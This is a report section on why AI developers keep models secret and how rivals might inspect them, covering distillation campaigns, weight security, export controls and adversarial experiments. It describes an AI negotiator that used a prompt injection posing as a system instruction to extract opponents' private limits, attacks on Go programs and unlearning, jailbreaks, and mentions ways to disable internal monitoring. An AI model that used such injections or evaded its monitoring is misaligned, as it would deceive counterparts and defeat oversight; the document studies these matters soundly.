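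### Copying a model through its answers

Many of the recent accusations between developers concern distillation rather than stolen files. The copier sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The copier never obtains the teacher's weights, but the student's behaviour moves towards the teacher's. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The copier can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and train the student to earn higher grades.

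Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but disputes arise when one company distils another's model without permission. Customers see a model's answers, so a developer would struggle to claim them as a trade secret, and trade-secret law allows rivals to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. A developer has a stronger case if the copier broke the developer's terms of service or lied to get an account.

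Developers have complained about distillation since early 2025, when OpenAI first drew attention to it. The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, a US company that does not sell its Claude models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million more through 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven firms (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

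| Accused firm | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
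| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; accused of running a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; accused of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges |

These numbers measure traffic, not how much ability anyone copied. The September count for Alibaba is five times the June count, although the two periods overlap. Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba in the meantime, or most of the traffic may have come late.

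Anthropic attributed the first three campaigns by matching IP addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

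The US government has made similar accusations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six firms and describes distillation as the core of their strategy.

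Few of the accused have answered in detail. Alibaba did not reply to a request for comment from the state-owned *Global Times* (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*), and Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment about Kratsios's post (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). China's Ministry of Commerce did respond, calling the agencies' claims groundless, describing distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatening countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had said that many US companies distil Chinese models. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

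Critics outside the Chinese government have also objected. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled its model, some of whom pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That history may weaken Anthropic's moral position, but it has no bearing on whether the alleged distillation took place.

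Anthropic's account is the stronger evidence because it gives dates, methods and numbers of accounts. But the company gains commercially if governments restrict its competitors, and it has long supported export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory is weaker as independent confirmation because some of its dates conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek copied US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already published R1 in January 2025.

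An inspection could settle much of the dispute over whether Moonshot trained on answers from Anthropic's models. The best evidence against Moonshot would be a match between its training data and the answers in Anthropic's logs, but each company keeps its own records secret. A neutral examiner with access to both sets of records could look for matches and report only how many there were.

### What this means for black-box inspection

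An owner can't make inspection safe just by withholding the weights. If Alder sent 100,000 invented offers to Birch's agent and trained a model on the replies, the model would roughly imitate that agent, and Alder could use it to rehearse the van negotiation. The model would get some replies wrong, but Alder could improve it with each real deal.

Defences against distillation also hinder inspectors. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and an inspector measuring how often Birch's agent breaks its promises would send similar prompts. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which makes transcripts less useful both to copiers and to inspectors looking for signs of a planned defection. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If the system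 mistook an inspector for a copier, the inspector would be evaluating answers that the model doesn't give to real counterparts.

Birch could register Alder's inspector in advance, switch these defences off for that account, cap the number of queries and forbid training on the answers. A low cap would limit the leak. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so the cap would have to be well below the millions in the table. A negotiating style is also much narrower than general programming skill, so a few thousand replies might be enough to copy it. But a low cap also makes the inspection less reliable, because rare betrayals take many tests to find.

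### When rivals may not share

Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, even when both are willing. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrain competition, and exchanging sensitive information can count as part of such an agreement or as evidence of one. Exchanges about prices, costs and future plans carry the most legal risk. A developer's training schedule reveals when it will release its next model, and a carrier's system prompt may contain its lowest price.

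A safety agreement can also create legal problems. If two leading developers promised to hold back any model that failed the other's inspection, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Even if they had an excellent reason, a court could ask whether customers paid more or waited longer as a result, and whether the two had used the inspections to keep a third company out.

A neutral intermediary reduces the risk, which is one reason Avin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that independent teams carry out red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also proposed that developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. Shared technical standards can also raise antitrust concerns, but according to the paper, these ease if governments make the standards compulsory, or if companies write them in an open process or offer access on fair terms.

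The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers a channel of this kind. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Developers also warn each other about attempts to copy their models. Anthropic passes technical indicators of distillation to other laboratories and cloud providers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI want such exchanges to become routine. In all these cases a company warns its rivals about a shared danger without letting them examine its own model, which is what Birch would need from Alder.

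In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help each other counter them. The exemption did not cover sharing prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. Legislators could create a similar exemption for AI safety to protect two developers that compare test results. An exemption for mutual inspection would be much harder to draft, because a model's weights and training records contain both safety evidence and competitive plans.

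Under existing law, companies can ask the US Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. They had less general guidance after December 2024, when the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which others guard most closely. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, Moonshot published those of Kimi K2 that July, and both stayed in business. Publishing attracts users, who may then pay the developer to run the model for them, and outside programmers build tools that make it more useful. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, showing that by early September 2026 Chinese models had led US ones in weekly use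 for 19 weeks. Not all of those Chinese models have public weights, but the figures make it hard to argue that a developer must keep its weights secret to find customers.

If Birch's agent ran on a published model, Alder could download the weights and test them in private for as long as it liked. It could try situations that Birch would never agree to stage, and search the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Birch could not tamper with the answers, because Alder would run the model on its own machines. Birch could examine the same file, so the inspection would give neither side an advantage. But Alder could also use the download to rehearse, and so could everyone else who deals with Birch.

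Moonshot and DeepSeek published these models without their full training data, so anyone investigating whether the companies copied Claude's answers has to rely on indirect evidence. A downloaded model also lacks the owner's system prompt, monitoring and any private training the owner added later.

Customers also can't tell from a published model file which model is answering them. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the replies as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. If this is right, a customer could have studied every number in Kimi K2's published file and still received answers from another company's model.

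Alder could compare a short digital fingerprint of the published weights with one from the file on Birch's server. This proves something only if Alder can trust that the second fingerprint comes from the file the server is really using.

### Is secrecy a pretext?

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem* that owners of automated systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, may invoke trade secrets to hide poor work. They treat whoever runs such a system as an agent of the public, and an agent with something to hide benefits from secrecy even without competitors. They mention New York City, where school officials partly justify withholding details of the admissions lottery on grounds of trade secrecy, although the lottery has no competitors.

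Their argument about commercial companies starts from the purpose of trade secrecy, which is to let innovators recover investments that others could otherwise exploit for free. If a company can recover its costs another way, such as by being first to market or getting a patent, society gets little in return for the secrecy. Secrecy can even let a company profit without improving its product, because buyers who can't judge how well a system works will pay for one that merely seems good.

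Cofone and Strandburg propose limited disclosure, starting with a system's pattern of errors, which an owner can reveal without revealing how the system works. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group or go mostly in one direction, the law would require the owner to disclose more unless the owner could justify keeping the rest secret. Disclosure could be made in stages or only to certain audiences. They think the law could ordinarily require owners to reveal the characteristics of their training data and their main design choices without harming innovation.

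The best reply is that the fear of copying is most realistic when the information goes to rival AI developers. Cofone and Strandburg accept that society may benefit from keeping some information away from competitors. A lender loses little by listing the facts it considers in a loan application, because it makes its money by lending. A leading AI developer's choice and mixture of training data may be a large part of what makes its model better than its rivals' models. Being first to market also protects a developer less if MiniMax could turn to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

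The same records can contain both a real trade secret and something embarrassing, so a developer's motive for withholding them can be hard to determine. The offers it refuses provide some evidence. A developer that refuses to let a competitor read its training records is being prudent. If it also refuses a neutral examiner who is bound by a contract with heavy penalties and would report only pass or fail, fear of copying explains less of the refusal. That fear is still part of the explanation, because examiners can leak and contracts can fail.

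Starting with errors could work for the van swap. Each carrier could publish what share of its agent's promises it had kept, broken down by type of partner, without disclosing any files. If Alder kept 98% of its promises to large customers and 70% of those to competitors, Birch would have grounds to ask for a closer inspection before sending any vans. Someone would still have to check the figures against both sides' delivery records, and a good record in small deals would not rule out a deliberate betrayal in a large one.

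## National-security secrecy: model theft, export controls and military use

If Alder steals Birch's routing method, a court can order Alder to stop using it and pay compensation, but a government has no such remedy when a foreign intelligence service copies the country's most capable AI model. Governments therefore have their own reasons to keep weights secret and may object to an inspection that both developers want.

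### Why a state would want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights attract thieves more than anything else a developer holds because they combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

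The owner of a model cannot recall a stolen copy. By mid-2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, and the developer's monitoring doesn't cover the stolen copy because it runs on the developer's own servers.

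Model weights can fill terabytes, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Methods are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some of them. They recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people hold a complete insight. An inspector who wants to understand how a whole system behaves needs access across those compartments.

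### How well developers protect weights

RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures RAND listed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
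| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

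In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This was a personal impression, since developers don't publish which level they have reached.

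In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it aimed to protect its strongest models against most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders (people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights) or state programmes that specifically target the company. This resembles SL3 without full protection against insiders. Anthropic kept the same limits in the August edition and added that no leading AI developer could yet stop the state attackers it had excluded, according to a security blog's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

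Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. Developers are adding computing sites with uneven security, and attackers are improving as the models do. As developers block distillation and check their customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the exclusion of state attackers unacceptable now that the company holds an internal model more capable than those it sells. Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than it currently practices. Its 2026 policy names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

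These admissions weaken one argument for refusing inspectors, because if a determined state could already steal the weights, keeping its inspectors out protects less than it appears to. But such a theft is expensive and may fail, and an inspection could give that state a cheaper, legal way in. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes using access that the organisation holding them has approved. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. They never reached the weights, but like inspectors, they were outsiders to whom Anthropic had given some access.

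Future security measures could make inspection both slower and safer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for stopping an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Under the draft, all work that needs direct access to the weights, including studying a model's internal activity, would happen inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network with no connection to the outside world.

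An inspector's software would have to pass testing and be digitally signed before it could run in the enclave. Staff would screen the inspector's test prompts for attacks and might mistake a legitimate test for abuse, as the defences against distillation might. The draft also treats a model's outputs as critical assets, so even black-box access would need protection. However, the enclave's physical limit on outgoing data would suit an inspection well, because it could let a short report out while making it impractical to take a copy of the weights.

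### The case of Linwei Ding

The most prominent US prosecution for stealing AI secrets on behalf of a foreign state ended without proof that the state was involved. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said the files went to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described the chips, hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, but did not include a model's weights. Prosecutors said the thefts began while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding.

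In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that Ding had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

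Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August. He ruled that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*), and each carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria imposed a prison term of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

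The ruling concerned what Ding knew and intended, and did not settle whether the Chinese government could have obtained the files later from a company he worked with. A developer that admits a foreign inspector faces similar uncertainty, because it can check who employs the inspector but cannot track where the information goes afterwards. A government can refuse the visit without proof beyond reasonable doubt.

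### Export controls on weights

Governments can also stop owners who want to share their weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that put model weights on the export-control list for the first time. It covered closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. Controlling those would have achieved little, since a foreign buyer could download something as good.

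In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened US companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. Withdrawing the rule removed the only US export control written specifically for model weights but left the general export regulations in place. These regulations cover technologies on the control list and also require licences for exports that the sender knows will support certain weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence services. A company planning an inspection in late 2026 would have to start from these general rules and check whether any newer control applied to its model.

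If a US company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the general export rules usually treat this as an export to that person's country, although they exempt permanent residents. Letting the person look is enough if it reveals the technology. So a company could make an export by showing controlled technology to an engineer from a Chinese developer in a San Francisco office, even if the engineer copied nothing.

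Whether the visit needed a licence would depend on whether the technology was controlled for China and how much the inspection revealed. Giving the engineer a copy of the weights would clearly transfer them. A person could learn almost nothing from reading weights on a screen, but a white-box test might reveal the model's design or training methods. Sharing only a pass or fail result would probably reveal no technology. The regulations do not make these distinctions for AI inspections, so a careful developer would ask the Commerce Department for a written opinion before the visit.

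China has also restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020, including methods for personalising recommendations. Mutual inspection between an American and a Chinese developer might therefore need approval from both governments.

### Classified and military use

When a government uses a model for classified work, even the developer may not know what the model is doing. Anthropic's February report describes Claude Gov, a version given extra training for national-security work so that it refuses fewer relevant requests. It runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from approved networks, and Anthropic said it was not monitoring their use. The company had tested one version, based on Sonnet 4.5, and found it roughly similar to the commercial model, but it listed the alignment of the other versions as unknown. Even a thorough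 inspection of the commercial model would therefore give a rival little evidence about the model the government was using.

A military model's prompts, tool lists and logs can be more sensitive than its weights. Suppose an army uses an AI agent to plan its supplies. The agent's system prompt may name the units it serves, and its list of tools may show which satellites and databases it can consult. Its logs might contain an order to send fuel to a certain port three weeks before an attack. A log that exposes an intelligence source can endanger that person for years, whereas Alder's reservation price stops mattering to Birch once the van deal is over.

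Inspection can also show a rival how to defeat the system. To judge whether the supply agent is reliable, an inspector would look for inputs that make it fail, such as a sentence in a delivery note that causes it to ignore a warning. The inspector's government could keep that sentence secret and use it in war. The owner could try to fix every weakness the inspector reported, but would have no way of knowing about any the inspector withheld.

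Developers already withhold this kind of information from the public. In its August report, Anthropic admitted that there were simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, but described them only in an unredacted version. It also listed ten controls that protect its weights and blacked out its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Those details would be even more useful to a foreign military than to an ordinary criminal.

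### The secret US review framework

Secrecy can extend to the rules for checking AI systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI innovation and security, which led to a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the administration had given a preview to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

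More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers, which know what reviewers expect, while everyone else has to guess.

The government could reasonably keep part of such a framework secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a description of the most worrying results might help someone trying to build a weapon. Neither concern justifies hiding which models the government reviews, who reviews them or what happens after a failure. And if some developers have seen the document, it is hard to argue that letting the others read it would be too risky.

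The secrecy also keeps the review from reassuring a foreign rival. The Chinese government might take some comfort from knowing that US officials had tested a model for a tendency to act against instructions, but it doesn't know what the review covered.

### Where rivals could cooperate

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four areas of research where rival states might work together on safety. For each area, they asked whether joint work would make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage.

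| Area of joint work | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Exposure of chip designs and data-centre security, hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an "AI incident" | A state may steer the standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | The rival may reuse it to build stronger models, or tamper with it |
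| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon | The tests may reveal what a state knows about such weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easier areas. Protocols mostly consist of things both sides already know. Verification research looks relatively safe because it usually aims to confirm a claim, such as the size of a training run, and a method for doing that need not make any model more capable.

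Verification could itself create security risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may notice the building's security systems and their weaknesses. Engineers who design a tamper-proof meter for a rival's chips may need to know how those chips work. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, could uncover abilities that the developer didn't know its model had. A state that helps build the checking tool could also hide a backdoor in it and later fake its own compliance.

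Some of these leaks have partial remedies. The two sides could develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws. They could also agree in advance on how much an inspector's instruments can detect. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, carrying certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might measure a data centre's total electricity use without recording what each chip is doing.

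The favourable verdict applies to research on verification, which is much less risky than letting an inspector into a developer's facility. American and Chinese scientists could design a method together using a small public model, without either government exposing a secret. Secrets would be at risk again when someone applied the method to a proprietary model in a secure facility.

States have occasionally given safety technology to rivals. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a shared interest in avoiding accidents and to the simplicity of the early devices, which Americans could explain without revealing how their weapons worked. A method for keeping an AI agent within its instructions may be harder to separate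 from the model. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

### When secrecy leads to misjudgement

Secrecy also creates a security risk, because a state that cannot see what its rival has may assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviets had only a handful ready to fire, but the United States had already begun expanding its own forces.

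AI could produce similar mistakes with less time to correct them. Thiergart argues that the temptation to sabotage a rival will grow as AI systems take over AI research, because a developer that loses even a few weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. For example, suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is close to automating AI research. Leaving a close rival alone would do the state 10 units of harm, and sabotaging any rival would do it 2 units through retaliation and risk. Waiting would do 3 units of harm on average, so the state chooses sabotage, even though it thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival is not close. A reliable inspection would prevent the attack when the rival is not close.

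Inspection would also confirm the target in the other 30% of cases, so a state that really was close would refuse it. But a state that was far behind might refuse as well, to hide the weak points in its data centres, much as Country 2 kept inspectors out in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example. Its rival would then be unable to tell whether it was close, and sabotage would still look like the better choice.

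The facts that would correct such a misjudgement are much less detailed than a model's weights. They include roughly how much computing power a rival uses for training, how much of its research AI systems do, and whether a person has to approve an agent's military actions. A state could disclose its training compute as a range and still protect its models. The share of research done by AI is harder to disclose safely, because a rival would learn from it how much it has to fear and how soon it would have to act.

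## Experiments with AI agents that can read, exploit or confide in each other

An owner who refuses inspection for fear of exploitation is predicting that a rival could use what it learns to win. Since 2022, researchers have tested versions of this prediction, first in a board game and later with language models that bargain, read each other's programs or decide whether to share a secret.

### Practising on a copy of the opponent

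The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, an AI opponent, to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. During training, the adversary could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see its response, but it could not read the weights. Alder would have the same access if Birch lent it a copy of Birch's agent that Alder could run but not inspect. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

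The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped the trick, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched version. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. This adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, and 72% when KataGo took 10 million search steps before each move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

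The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against. The drop from 97% against the program it had practised against suggests that having a copy of a particular opponent can help an attacker a great deal, which supports owners who refuse to share one.

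Refusing inspection would not always be enough. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that someone else was running. The same trick also worked for the expert against Leela Zero. If Birch's agent shared a weakness with a published model, Alder could find it there without inspecting Birch's agent.

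KataGo's developers responded by training the program on positions containing such rings. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against one retrained version, but after more training it won 47% of games against that version at a higher search setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested longer versions of this defence and a second defence in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving over nine rounds.

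| Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacks that won 91% and 81% of games used about 6% and less than 5%, respectively, of the computing power that went into training the programs they beat. Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that version too.

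These results are a reason for the carriers to avoid standing access. Birch could fix whatever weakness Alder found on its first visit, but Alder could probably find another if it kept a working copy of each new version. The danger may be smaller for the carriers than in Go, because one Go player's win is always the other's loss, whereas both carriers gain from a fair van swap.

### Attacks on language models with and without the internals

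The Go adversaries did not need KataGo's weights, but attackers usually do better against language models when they have the weights than when they can only send messages. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports attacks on unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After one such treatment, Llama-3-8B answered 27.42% of a set of biology questions correctly. An attack guided by the model's internals raised the score to 62.45%, while two attacks that used only messages produced a score of 24.74%. Attacks with full access recovered the most knowledge in the great majority of cases tested, although messages alone worked better against some unlearning methods.

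Open-weight models may be no easier than closed ones to manipulate through conversation. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own tests, compares the two under the same message-only attacks. The attacks produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate, 20.4% for the closed models and 21.2% for the open ones. The two groups also differed in size and safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing weights. The result is consistent with the view that published weights give an attacker little help unless the attacker uses them to design the attack.

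An attacker may not need an exact copy of a model to design attacks that work on it. In tests on image classifiers, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that attacks designed on a separately trained stand-in succeeded less often than attacks designed on an exact replica. But an approximate copy, reconstructed from measurements of a chip's power use, worked as well as the replica after as few as 5,000 measurements. Reconstructing a deeper classifier required a prohibitive amount of computation, and large language models are much bigger than either classifier. Even so, a developer that lets an inspector attach instruments to its hardware would need to limit how finely those instruments can measure.

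Many firms build their agents by further training a public model. *One Leak Away* (2025) considers an attacker who has the public model but cannot reach the private version, and finds that exposure of the public model makes jailbreaks (messages that get past a model's safety training) more dangerous to the private one. Alder might therefore give an attacker useful information just by revealing which public model its agent came from.

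These attacks extracted forbidden answers or caused a classifier to mislabel pictures. None was used to get a better price from a rival's agent, and methods that work for those purposes may not work in a negotiation.

### Negotiators that learn the other side's limits

Evidence about bargaining comes mainly from a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bought and sold furniture and negotiated rental and employment contracts. The study's later version covers 180,098 negotiations, up from about 120,000 in an earlier version.

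One entrant's agent, Inject+Voss, got its opponents to reveal their private limits by sending a message that looked like a system instruction, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). It asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". If the opponent later proposed worse terms than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, and the opponent reconsidered.

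Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction, which lowered its place in a competition that scored both. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so a dissatisfied opponent could not refuse to deal with it again. The agent also combined the limits it stole from opponents with a practised bargaining technique, and the competition did not separate the two effects.

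Another agent in the same competition was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, but it struggled to claim value because opponents often walked away. With a stolen limit, an agent can push its opponent almost to the point of walking away without losing the deal.

The agent that earned the most points in negotiations over several issues was instructed to plan at length before each negotiation and to hide its plan from its counterpart. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value the two sides created, and only one agent left its counterparts more satisfied. This helps the case for secrecy because it suggests that agents can find mutually useful trades without revealing their strategy.

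Secrecy about price limits can still make both sides lose a deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses a bargaining game in which a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be any amount from 20 to 100. In the shortest version, one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses. If a seller with a cost of 40 does not know the buyer's value, its best price is 70, which balances a larger profit against the risk of refusal. If it does know, it can ask for 1 less than the buyer's value, as Birch could after reading Alder's prompt.

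| Buyer's value | Value hidden, price 70 | Value known to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Seller gains 30, buyer gains 10 | Price 79: seller gains 39, buyer gains 1 |
| 60 | No deal | Price 59: seller gains 19, buyer gains 1 |

Revealing the buyer's value saves the second deal, so the two sides together are better off, but the seller takes nearly all the gain. A buyer facing both cases would rather keep its value secret and sometimes lose a deal.

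Language models that keep their limits private seem to lose few deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to the delay. The benchmark also assumes private information, so secrecy alone does not explain the extra rounds, and they might persist even if the models revealed their limits to each other.

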